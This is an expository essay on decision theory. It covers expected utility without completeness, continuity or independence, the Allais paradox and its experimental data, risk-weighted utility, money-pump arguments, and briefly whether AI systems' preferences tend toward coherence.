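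Aumann (1964) corrected *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* in a paper of the same title, reporting that one of its further theorems was false as stated. That theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity axiom is stronger.

Manolo shows that this approach works for lotteries over a compact space, even with infinitely many outcomes, where Aumann had concluded that it would fail. A countable list of functions always represents the preferences in this setting. Scaling the functions down so that their sum is finite and adding them gives a one-way utility function, because when one lottery is strictly preferred to another, at least one function is higher for it and none is lower.

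### Choosing when nothing is best

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no option that is at least as good as all the others. The economist Amartya Sen would permit the agent to choose any maximal option, meaning that no available option is better than it. In the example, A, B and C are all maximal, so the drinker may choose any of them but not D. Chang is stricter and holds that a choice between options on a par can be justified, but a choice between truly incomparable ones can't.

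Any option that maximises a one-way utility function is maximal, but this method can miss other maximal options. If u₁ and u₂ get non-negative weights that aren't both zero, A or B always has a higher weighted total than C. We can still find C by using w together with the preferences, because an option is maximal exactly when no available option that is at least as good as it has a higher value of w. In *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, Gorno and Monteiro (2025) work out when a one-way function exists for preferences that need not be transitive, and use a single one to find all the maximal options.

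C is a doubtful choice. The drinker has no preference between C and tea or between C and coffee, but each utility function ranks another option above C. Sen's rule permits C only because a coin toss between tea and coffee isn't available. If it were, its expected utility would be 0.75 under both functions, which is higher than C's, so C would no longer be maximal.

With the same freedom, the drinker can go from tea with a biscuit to coffee and then to plain tea over several choices. Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences begin this way.

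A puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare concerns a single choice under risk. Suppose a coin toss determines the drink:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Tea with a biscuit | Coffee with a biscuit |
| Y | Coffee | Tea |

X guarantees a biscuit and gives the same chances of tea and coffee as Y. But whichever way the coin lands, the drinker can't say that X turned out better than Y, because tea with a biscuit is incomparable with coffee, and coffee with a biscuit is incomparable with tea. Hare recommends X, but philosophers still disagree.

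The multi-utility theorem supports Hare's view, because both utility functions give X an expected value of 0.85 and Y 0.75. The preference for X follows from independence and the assumption that only the final probabilities matter, since Y is the same lottery as one that gives tea on heads and coffee on tails. People who think there is no reason to prefer X must therefore reject one of those two assumptions. With complete preferences, the conflict can't arise, because an option with better overall chances must turn out better in at least one state.

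### Infinitely many outcomes

Dubra and colleagues left open whether their theorem also holds for lotteries with finitely many possible results drawn from any set of outcomes. Leonetti answered that it does if the set is finite or countable. For every uncountable set, some preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity axiom but have no multi-utility representation.

This doesn't contradict the theorem for compact spaces, because the two continuity axioms use different notions of convergence. In the original theorem, $99, $99.90, $99.99 and so on converge to $100, so the person who only wants money for a $100 train ticket violates continuity. Leonetti's axiom is weaker because fewer sequences converge. Under it, lotteries converge only if the expected value of every function converges, whether the function is continuous or not. The person's utility jumps at $100, so those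 sums don't converge to $100, and the person satisfies the axiom.

The proof fails at the step that separates the cone from the changes outside it. The axiom guarantees that the cone contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. This makes the cone closed if there are countably many outcomes, but with uncountably many, a convex cone can contain all these limits without being closed. There may then be a change outside the cone that no flat boundary separates from it.

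McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, found the same dividing line for Herstein and Milnor's mixture continuity. They repair the theorem by adding an axiom called countable domination, which requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that the difference in value between any other ranked pair is at most some finite multiple of the difference between a pair on the list. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many preferences over uncountably many outcomes satisfy it.

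With a stronger continuity axiom, Leonetti can also guarantee that all the utility functions are bounded. For example, a lottery might give a drink worth n with probability 1/n, and otherwise give milk, which is worth 0. Its expected utility is 1 for every n. If we test convergence only with bounded functions, these lotteries converge to milk for certain as n grows, because the chance of getting anything else shrinks to zero. Continuity would then make milk at least as good as a drink worth 1, which is a contradiction. So an agent who satisfies this version of continuity can't have a utility function that gives drinks arbitrarily high values.

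### Without continuity as well

If an agent violates both completeness and continuity, independence and transitivity still guarantee a set of lexicographic lists, and the agent prefers one lottery to another only if no list ranks it lower. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, give the example of someone who values fame, love and money. For f units of fame, l units of love and m units of money, this person's values are

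x = ⅔f + ⅓l, y = ⅓f + ⅔l, and m.

One option is at least as good as another if its x and y are both at least as high and, when both are equal, its m is at least as high too. A unit of fame has the values (⅔, ⅓, 0) and a unit of love has (⅓, ⅔, 0), so they are incomparable. But two units of either are better than one unit of the other. No amount of money added to either side settles the comparison between one unit of each. Money matters only when x and y are both tied, so fame and love are infinitely more valuable than money.

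We can represent these preferences with two lists, (x, y, m) and (y, x, m), both compared lexicographically. One option is at least as good as another exactly when it ranks at least as high on both lists. The shorter lists (x, m) and (y, m) wouldn't be enough. Two units of fame have the same y, ⅔, as one unit of love plus some money, so the love and money would rank higher on (y, m), even though the person prefers the fame.

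The small-improvement test still shows that fame and love aren't equally good, because adding a dollar to one doesn't make it better than the other. But a large enough improvement of the same kind no longer has to make one option better. A better biscuit could eventually make tea preferable to coffee, while no amount of money added to a unit of fame or a unit of love will make it preferable to the other.

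Leonetti shows that utility functions can represent preferences even without transitivity. If each lottery is at least as good as itself and preferences satisfy independence, there is a collection of sets of utility functions such that p ≿ q exactly when every set contains at least one function whose expected value is at least as high for p as for q.

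## Without independence: real values that are not expectations

An agent who violates continuity or completeness still compares lotteries by expected utilities, but needs a list or a set of them. If an agent violates only independence, Debreu's theorem still gives every lottery a single real number, but that number need not be the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities.

### Parallel straight lines

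With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits this diagram to Marschak. In the usual version, the horizontal axis shows the chance of the worst outcome and the vertical axis shows the chance of the best. The middle outcome gets the remaining probability, so the lottery at the bottom left corner gives the middle outcome for certain. Moving up or to the left makes a lottery better.

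An indifference curve joins lotteries that are equally good. If the utilities are u₁ < u₂ < u₃, and p₁ and p₃ are the chances of the worst and best outcomes, a curve contains the points at which

p₁u₁ + (1 − p₁ − p₃)u₂ + p₃u₃ = k

for some constant k. This is a straight line with slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂), which doesn't depend on k, so all the curves are parallel. For the drinker with utilities of 0 for milk, 0.6 for coffee and 1 for tea, the slope is 1.5. Each extra 1% chance of milk has to come with an extra 1.5% chance of tea. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that the slope of a single line is enough to work out the agent's preferences over the whole triangle, and that steeper lines mean more aversion to risk.

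Independence makes the indifference curves straight and parallel. If p ∼ q, mixing each of them with q gives αp + (1−α)q ∼ q, so every lottery on the segment between p and q is equally good, and the curve is straight. The curves are parallel because, under independence, the preference between two lotteries depends only on the direction of their difference, so a direction that leaves the agent indifferent at one point does so everywhere. Without independence, an agent's curves can be straight but not parallel.

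### The Allais choices

Allais's example has two choices, one between A and B and one between C and D. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters turned into $1 million and $5 million. A single draw settles each gamble:

| Option | 89% of draws | 10% of draws | 1% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
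| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes how a chooser called Maurice reasons. He chooses A because it guarantees a million, and for him B's chance of a larger prize doesn't make up for the risk of getting nothing. With either C or D he may well get nothing, and his chances of winning are nearly the same, so he chooses D for its larger prize.

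No utility function fits both choices. If A is better than B, then

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0). If D is better than C, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) leaves 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m). The two results contradict each other, whatever the utilities are.

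In the triangle, the steps from A to B and from C to D both go 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up, a slope of 10. Choosing A means the indifference curves near A are steeper than 10, and choosing D means those near C and D are flatter. The curves therefore spread apart, a pattern economists call "fanning out".

### How many people choose this way

In a 1989 experiment with hypothetical prizes by the economist John Conlisk, 43.6% of 236 students chose A and D, and 6.8% chose B and C. Both pairs violate independence. The other half made choices consistent with some utility function.

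*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-analysed data from 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The table shows four of the experiments. The last, by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, used different probabilities. Its risky option in the first choice had a 20% chance of the best prize and a 25% chance of nothing.

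| Experiment | People | A and D | B and C | Consistent with expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, hypothetical millions | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% | 49.6% |
| Conlisk, same gambles presented in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% | 72.2% |
| Conlisk, small real prizes | 49 | 4.1% | 6.1% | 89.8% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% | 40.6% |

Across all the data, Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse when the prizes were hypothetical, but slightly less common than its reverse when they were real. The pattern was also more likely when the middle prize was close to the top one.

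These results are stronger evidence against fanning out than against the claim that people violate independence. In the last experiment, 59% of the participants violated independence, 56.2% in the direction opposite to Allais's and 3.2% in the same direction. Careless answers probably explain some violations, but they are unlikely to produce such an uneven split. However, Conlisk's second experiment suggests that many people follow the axiom once the presentation separates the part that the two gambles share.

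Violations of independence also affect the calibration in the proof of the theorem. An observer can build a person's utility function for money from gambles with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of the better prize. If the person satisfies independence, all three probabilities should give the same function. Machina reports that experimenters tended to get higher utility functions when they used higher probabilities. For such people, the utilities depend on which gambles the observer uses.

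### Utility functions that vary between lotteries

The first alternative to independence assumes only that a lottery's value changes smoothly with the probabilities. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed how much of the usual theory survives. Let V(p) be the value of lottery p. The local utility of outcome x at p is the rate at which V rises with the probability of x:

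uₚ(x) = ∂V/∂p(x).

For small changes in the probabilities, the agent acts as if maximising the expected value of uₚ. After a large change, the local utilities may be different.

The parent who would rather toss a coin for a car than give it outright to either child might rank lotteries by the son's chance multiplied by the daughter's. Each child's local utility is then the other child's chance. When the son has a 30% chance, his local utility is 0.7 and the daughter's is 0.3, so the parent wants to raise his chance. At 50% the local utilities are equal, and above 50% the daughter's is higher.

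Some results about expected utility carry over if they hold for every local utility function. For example, an agent dislikes every pure increase in risk exactly when all the local utility functions for money are concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Indifference curves that fan out correspond to local functions that become more averse to risk as the lottery gets better. In the Allais choices, someone with an 89% chance of a million would be unlucky to miss it and may not want to take a further risk if they do, while someone who expects nothing from the 89% has less to protect.

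Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, keeps more of the independence axiom. His betweenness axiom requires that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as each of them, and that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery rank strictly between them. The indifference curves are then straight but need not be parallel.

Each line can have its own utility function. If we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0 on every line, the value of a lottery p is the number v that solves

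Σ p(x)u(x, v) = v.

The value appears on both sides of the equation because it determines which utilities to use. Suppose a million dollars has utility 0.76 + 0.2v, so that its utility is higher on better lines. For A, the equation is 0.76 + 0.2v = v, so v is 0.95. For B, it is 0.10 + 0.89(0.76 + 0.2v) = v, which gives about 0.945. The same method gives about 0.085 for C and 0.10 for D, so this agent prefers A to B and D to C, which are the Allais choices.

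Betweenness is useful in game theory because an equilibrium may require players to randomise between equally good moves, and an agent who disliked all such mixtures would refuse to do so. But it still rules out the preferences of the parent, who likes the coin toss better than either of two equally good options.

### Weights that depend on rank

Another way to change the formula is to keep one utility function and change the weights. Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty in the emergence of generalized expected utility theory*, recalls an early attempt from 1977 that replaced each probability p with a weight w(p). Suppose someone values money linearly and gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.4. An even chance of $100 or $101 is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 101 = 80.4, so this person would prefer a certain $100 to a gamble that pays at least $100. The journal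 that published the theory received many comments pointing out the error, including one from Quiggin.

Quiggin's solution was to let an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and choose a function f that never decreases, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The value of the lottery is

Σ [f(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − f(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)]u(xᵢ).

The weights now always add up to 1, and making an outcome better can't lower the value. This theory, called rank-dependent utility, lets an agent give extra weight to extreme outcomes, such as a one-in-100,000 chance of a job paying $1 million a year, without giving it to every equally improbable ordinary income.

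Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has the same mathematical form when the probabilities are given, but she presents it as a theory of what is rational. It starts with the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and adds each possible improvement:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ)[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], for i from 2 to n.

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, and the risk function r determines how much weight that probability gets. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) notes that the theory therefore permits all the preferences that expected utility permits and many others.

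Thoma and Weisberg's *Risk writ large* (2017) describes Buchak's model of the Allais choices, in which r(p) = p² and the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.89 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02 |

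With these utilities, an expected-utility maximiser chooses B and D, while Buchak's agent chooses A and D. For Buchak's agent, raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the sum, more than nine times the 0.0021 added by raising it from 10% to 11%.

All these theories assign each lottery a real number, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher number. But that number is no longer a probability-weighted average of fixed utilities. Rank-dependent theories change the weights, Dekel's theory changes the utilities from one indifference line to the next, and in Machina's general approach the number may not be an average at all. For Buchak's agent, an even chance of $5 million or nothing is worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, although the average of the two utilities is 1. The values of lotteries are also only ordinal. Cubing them all would leave every choice unchanged, and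 without independence there need not be a version that is linear in the probabilities.

People's preferences may not fit even a single real number per lottery. In experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose between a bet with a good chance of a modest prize and a bet with a smaller chance of a larger one, and later put a price on each. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people set a higher selling price on the bet with the larger prize in every pair where they had chosen the other bet. If a price is the sum that the person finds as good as the bet, these preferences violate transitivity, so no real-valued function fits them. Psychologists tend to explain the pattern by saying that choosing and pricing are different mental processes, in which case there is no single set of preferences to represent.

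### Should what did not happen matter?

The best argument for independence is still that only one branch of a lottery can occur, so the branches that don't occur should not matter. In the Allais table, covering the first column makes A identical to C and B identical to D. Maurice therefore lets his choice depend on a prize that his choice does not affect.

Savage made the Allais choices when he first saw them, but decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Machina, however, describes three studies that gave people written arguments for and against independence, and none found a predominant shift towards it. These studies make it hard to claim that everybody who understands the axiom accepts it, though they don't refute the argument for it.

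Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, adds that anyone who violates independence will sometimes turn down free information. Suppose Buchak's agent can find out, before choosing between A and B, whether the draw falls in the 89%. If it doesn't, A gives a million for certain, worth 1, and B gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. The agent would then choose B. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing B, worth 0.9901, while an uninformed agent chooses A, worth 1. So the agent would rather not know. (An agent who could commit to A in advance and stick to it, as in the theory of resolute choice, would have no reason to refuse.)

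Critics of independence reply that the spread of a gamble can matter in itself. Buchak compares two people who prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility can explain both preferences only by making the second $50 worth less. Buchak thinks this leaves out part of practical reasoning. People must decide what they want, how likely each act is to bring it about, and how far to trade a guarantee of something fairly good against a chance of something better, and expected utility allows only one answer to the last question.

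Explaining all caution by the curvature of the utility function also has strange consequences. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

The disagreement is about whether every reason for choosing a gamble must come from one of its outcomes. If so, the shared column can't matter. But the essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues that a chooser is one agent facing the whole distribution, and that the shared 89% is part of a guarantee in the first Allais choice but not in the second. Since only one outcome can occur, outcomes can't affect one another the way milk improves or spoils tea, but that doesn't show that it's wrong for a person to care about the worst result a gamble allows.

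The answers Buchak's own formula gives can depend on how finely outcomes are described. Expected utility gives the same answer whether we treat "$1 million" as one outcome or as many possible lives with a million dollars, as long as the one outcome gets the average utility of the many. Risk-weighted utility doesn't, so Buchak holds that it applies only to outcomes that specify everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of ways life could go, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where a million adds 1. The agent with r(p) = p² now prefers B to A, by 0.900 to 0.887, and still prefers D to C. A was attractive because it was certain, but it no longer is once the prize is a range of possible lives. Halving the spread and making the agent slightly more cautious brings the Allais pattern back, but only if the agent is almost certain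 that bad luck won't cancel out the million. This is a serious problem for the formula as an explanation of Maurice's choices, though it does not show that he is wrong to care about guarantees.

### The coin toss and finer outcomes

The parent's preference for tossing a coin is harder to call a mistake, because the toss gives both children a fair chance.

Defenders of independence can describe the outcomes more finely, as *VNM expected utility theory* suggests. Let S and D stand for giving the car outright to the son or the daughter, and S′ and D′ for the son or the daughter winning it in a fair toss. If S′ is better than S and D′ is better than D, then ½S′ + ½D′ can be better than both S and D without violating any of the axioms. This also explains why the parent doesn't toss again after the son wins. Another toss would improve on S, but the result is S′, which is already fair.

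The same approach works for Maurice. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse for him than getting nothing from a long shot. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, B is worth 1.09 before we count the disappointment, so for him to prefer the sure million, the disappointing nothing would have to be very bad, worth less than −9. If $5 million is worth only 1.2, anything below −1 is enough, and D still beats C by 0.12 to 0.11.

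The reply conflicts with two of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including S′ for certain, and the proof finds the utility of S′ by comparing that lottery with others. But S′ for certain would mean that the son is sure to win a fair toss against his sister, so the parent would need preferences about options that can't exist. And if a 70–30 toss is less fair than an even one, the outcome has to record the odds as well. Mixing two lotteries then changes the outcomes inside them, but the independence axiom requires those outcomes to stay the same. For agents who care where the randomness comes from, the forum post recommends a 1967 theory by Bolker, which determines their utilities less precisely.

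If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, the axioms also rule nothing out. For any real-valued ranking V of lotteries, we can relabel each outcome x of a lottery p as "x, from lottery p" and give it the utility V(p). The expected utility of p is then V(p), because all its outcomes have that utility. Every choice, including those in the Allais experiments, then maximises expected utility.

To prevent this, we need a rule about which differences between outcomes an agent may care about, and the four axioms don't contain one. Wakker favours building extra reasons into the model, but admits that defending independence this way may look circular. A rule could reasonably allow for fairness, since a daughter who loses a fair toss has been treated differently from one who was passed over. It could also allow for disappointment, since that too is something that happens to a person. But Bob may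 not expect to feel any disappointment. "Nothing, after a risk I could have avoided" then leaves him with the same amount of money as plain "nothing", and giving it a lower utility only restates the preference that the utility was supposed to explain.

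## Whether exploitation pushes agents toward the axioms

Another kind of argument for the axioms is that an agent can be exploited if it violates them. Someone who knows the agent's preferences could offer it a money pump, which is a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it certainly worse off.

This argument is popular among people who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system that doesn't maximise expected utility has vulnerabilities that waste its resources. If capable systems remove these vulnerabilities, they will end up maximising expected utility. The forum post *Money pumping* sums up the argument by calling other decision theories "bad for your wealth".

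The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that exploitation pushes agents toward the axioms, because it starts from an agent who already satisfies all four and involves no trades or losses. We need a separate argument for each axiom to get from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. Gustafsson (2022) tries to supply all four in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He assumes that agents know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily irrational.

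### Cyclic preferences

Suppose a drinker prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, and is holding a cup of tea. The host offers milk for the tea, then coffee for the milk, then tea for the coffee and one cent. The drinker accepts all three trades and ends up with tea again, one cent poorer. The only other assumption about the drinker's tastes is that the preference for tea over coffee is strong enough to pay a cent for.

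A drinker who looks ahead can escape. They know that they would accept the third trade, so accepting the second means ending up with tea and a cent less. They would rather have milk, so they stop after the first trade. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The drinker still starts with tea, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Pay a cent to keep the tea.
2. Swap the tea for coffee.
3. Swap the tea for milk.

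At the third offer, the drinker would take the milk. The second offer is therefore a choice between coffee and milk, and they would take the coffee. The first offer is then a choice between getting coffee and paying a cent for tea, so they pay the cent. They could have kept the tea for free by refusing all three offers. If small changes in the drinker's wealth don't affect their preferences, a longer series of offers can cost them over a million dollars.

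This pump assumes that the drinker's choice at each offer depends only on what they can still get, not on what they have already turned down. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a sure loss in some possible situation, however unlikely. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. Showing that a sure loss is possible may be enough for a theory of rationality, but a prediction about AI systems also requires that exploiters turn up often enough to matter.

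Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. Someone might be unable to taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, but prefer three lumps to one. Adding small prices turns these preferences into a cycle of strict preference. The person prefers three lumps for a cent to one lump for free, one lump for free to two lumps for half a cent, and two lumps for half a cent to three lumps for a cent. This step assumes completeness and that any difference in price, however small, breaks a tie.

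### Incomplete preferences

Now suppose the drinker can't rank coffee against tea, whether or not the tea comes with a biscuit. They hold tea with a biscuit, swap it for coffee, and then swap the coffee for plain tea. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but they have lost a biscuit.

They didn't have to make either trade, though. They could have stopped at the coffee, and the host would only have swapped one drink for another. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone. He also thinks a careful drinker would refuse the first trade, because it might lead to something worse than they already have and can't lead to anything better.

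He then uses this caution against the drinker. Suppose they start with plain tea, and a cent or two doesn't change whether they can rank tea against coffee. As before, accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | Result of accepting | What the cautious drinker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea, less 1 cent | Accepts, because refusing might lead to tea less 2 cents |
| 2 | Tea, less 2 cents | Might accept or refuse |
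| 3 | Coffee | Accepts, because refusing might lead to coffee less 1 cent |
| 4 | Coffee, less 1 cent | Might accept or refuse |

The drinker pays a cent at the first offer, although refusing all four would have left them with the tea for free.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a simple defence, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. A drinker who follows this rule and refuses the first offer won't pay two cents at the second, because they already turned down the same tea for one cent. If they refuse the free coffee at the third offer, they won't pay for coffee at the fourth. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to free coffee or free tea, so they have no reason to pay.

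The rule never makes the agent act against a strict preference, as long as strict preferences are transitive and the agent looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent who looked ahead would have taken A.

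Gustafsson objects to the rule because it violates separability. By the fourth offer, the free coffee is gone, and he sees nothing irrational in ignoring it, as one should any other sunk cost. But the prediction about AI systems doesn't depend on whether breaking the rule is irrational. If an agent can follow the rule without acting against its preferences, the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to complete those preferences.

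### Independence and sticking to a plan

Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. Mixing a 1/3 chance of getting nothing into both options of the first pair produces the second pair, so these preferences violate independence, as the Allais choices do.

The agent holds a ticket that depends on a die. On a roll of 1 to 4, it gets a coin toss for $3 million, and on a 5 or 6 it gets nothing. An exploiter announces that if the roll is 1 to 4, they will offer a certain $1 million in place of the coin toss before the coin lands. The agent knows it would accept, so keeping the ticket would give it a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which it likes less than the original 1/3 chance of $3 million. It therefore pays the exploiter a dollar not to make the offer. However the die and the coin land, the agent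 is a dollar poorer than if it had refused both deals.

This pump assumes foresight, separability and a willingness to pay some small amount for a preferred option, but not completeness. It works only if mixing reverses a strict preference. If mixing instead turns the preference into indifference, Gustafsson has to add completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. This happens with the purist, who prefers a guarantee of tea to any other lottery and is indifferent among the rest.

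In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived the independence axiom without mentioning exploitation, by imposing two conditions on an agent's choices in every finite decision tree. Dynamic consistency, in his sense, requires the agent to choose at each point as it would if the tree started there. Consequentialism requires what the agent ends up with to depend only on which lotteries are available, not on the order of the choices.

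These conditions imply independence. Suppose the agent chooses p over q. Put that choice after a chance event, so that the agent faces it with probability α and otherwise gets r. By dynamic consistency, the agent still chooses p, so overall it gets the lottery αp + (1−α)r. Then let the agent choose between αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r before the chance event. This choice offers the same two lotteries as the earlier one, so by consequentialism the agent must choose the first.

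Hammond's conditions also rule out incomplete preferences. For example, an agent might prefer tea with a biscuit to plain tea but be unable to rank coffee against either. If it may pick any option as long as it prefers no available alternative, it could swap the tea with a biscuit for coffee, then the coffee for plain tea. It would never pick plain tea if all three were offered at once, so its results depend on the order of the choices.

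An agent who violates independence must give up at least one of the two conditions. With sophisticated choice, the agent predicts its later choices and chooses the best option given those predictions. This keeps dynamic consistency, but the agent with the ticket pays the dollar. With resolute choice, the agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. It keeps the ticket, refuses the $1 million if the offer comes, and loses nothing. But it would have accepted the $1 million if the tree had started with that offer.

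Gustafsson argues against several versions of resolute choice. If the agent still prefers the $1 million when it refuses, it is choosing against its preference. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it avoids exploitation only by abandoning the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. If adopting the plan makes it unable to accept, it has an option that the original problem didn't include and that could have prohibitive drawbacks. If it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, he thinks that is irrational, because the reasons for the plan no longer apply.

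The third objection seems weak when we ask what AI systems will do. Whether a system can bind itself depends on how its developers built it, so we can't settle the matter by leaving that option out of the decision problem.

### Continuity

An agent that violates only continuity can't suffer a sure loss in any finite series of offers. For example, suppose a drinker puts avoiding poison before any improvement in the drink. When offered a series of swaps, they accept only lotteries they consider at least as good as the one they hold. By transitivity, they consider the last lottery at least as good as the first, so they can't end up with the first lottery minus a cent.

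If chance events come between the offers, we can work backwards from the end. At each choice, the drinker takes the best lottery they can still get. Independence implies that replacing the lottery in one branch with a better one never makes the whole plan worse. The plan they follow is therefore at least as good as every other plan, including refusing every offer.

Gustafsson accepts that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump. If the drinker's tea has a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing poison, they will pay a dollar to remove the risk, and would pay the same dollar if the risk were a trillion times smaller. The person who would give up green socks for any chance of immortality will also pay a dollar for a chance as small as the seller likes. In each case, the exploiter gets a fixed sum and gives up almost nothing.

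To call this irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for a change whose chance of making any difference is arbitrarily small. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the one against sure losses, but still finds it compelling. It is hard to see why anyone who rejects continuity would accept it, since the drinker does get the lower chance of poison they paid for.

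Even an agent who satisfies all four axioms can seem exploitable through an infinite series of trades. Suppose each trade adds a dollar, but anyone who accepts infinitely many must return all the money and pay a penalty. Each trade looks worth accepting. Gustafsson replies that an agent who expected to accept all the later trades would refuse the first, so rationality can't require accepting them all. He only sketches what the agent should do instead.

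### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents risk needless losses unless they maximise expected utility, although writers on AI safety have often said that such "coherence theorems" exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem derive utilities from axioms and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments construct bets that guarantee a loss, but they apply to agents whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability or who update those beliefs in the wrong way. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, an agent's policy is dominated by no other exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

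One reply is that every theorem has assumptions, and a plain-English summary can't list them all. There is also a simple theorem that assumes there are no money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one situation to another, with a negative price meaning that it would demand payment. If it would pay to go from x to y and from y to z, and no round trip makes it pay overall, then it must demand payment to go from z back to x. Thornley accepts this theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes a form of completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

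Other critics say that the gap was already known, and that the more serious question is whether an AI system will have goals at all. Thornley agrees that avoiding exploitation can't show that a system will have goals. A system with no preferences can't be exploited, because no trade can leave it with something it likes less.

Thornley describes the theorems correctly, and the missing assumption is important. But he goes too far in suspecting that the money-pump arguments for the other axioms all fail without completeness. Gustafsson's pumps against cycles and against strict reversals of preference under mixing don't assume it. These two results are still far from enough to establish expected utility, because an agent with a set of utility functions instead of a single one satisfies both conditions.

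### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers have also tested whether AI systems come closer to satisfying the axioms as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

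They then gave each outcome x a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the formula

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the model chooses x over y, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Larger models had more transitive preferences. In randomly sampled triples of outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

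The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how decisively and consistently a model chose, and larger models were more decisive. But the models couldn't answer that two outcomes were incomparable. When a model picked the option labeled "A" even after the outcomes were swapped, the researchers counted this as indifference, which made the utilities fit better. A model that couldn't compare the outcomes might answer the same way. The small-improvement test could distinguish indifference from incomparability.

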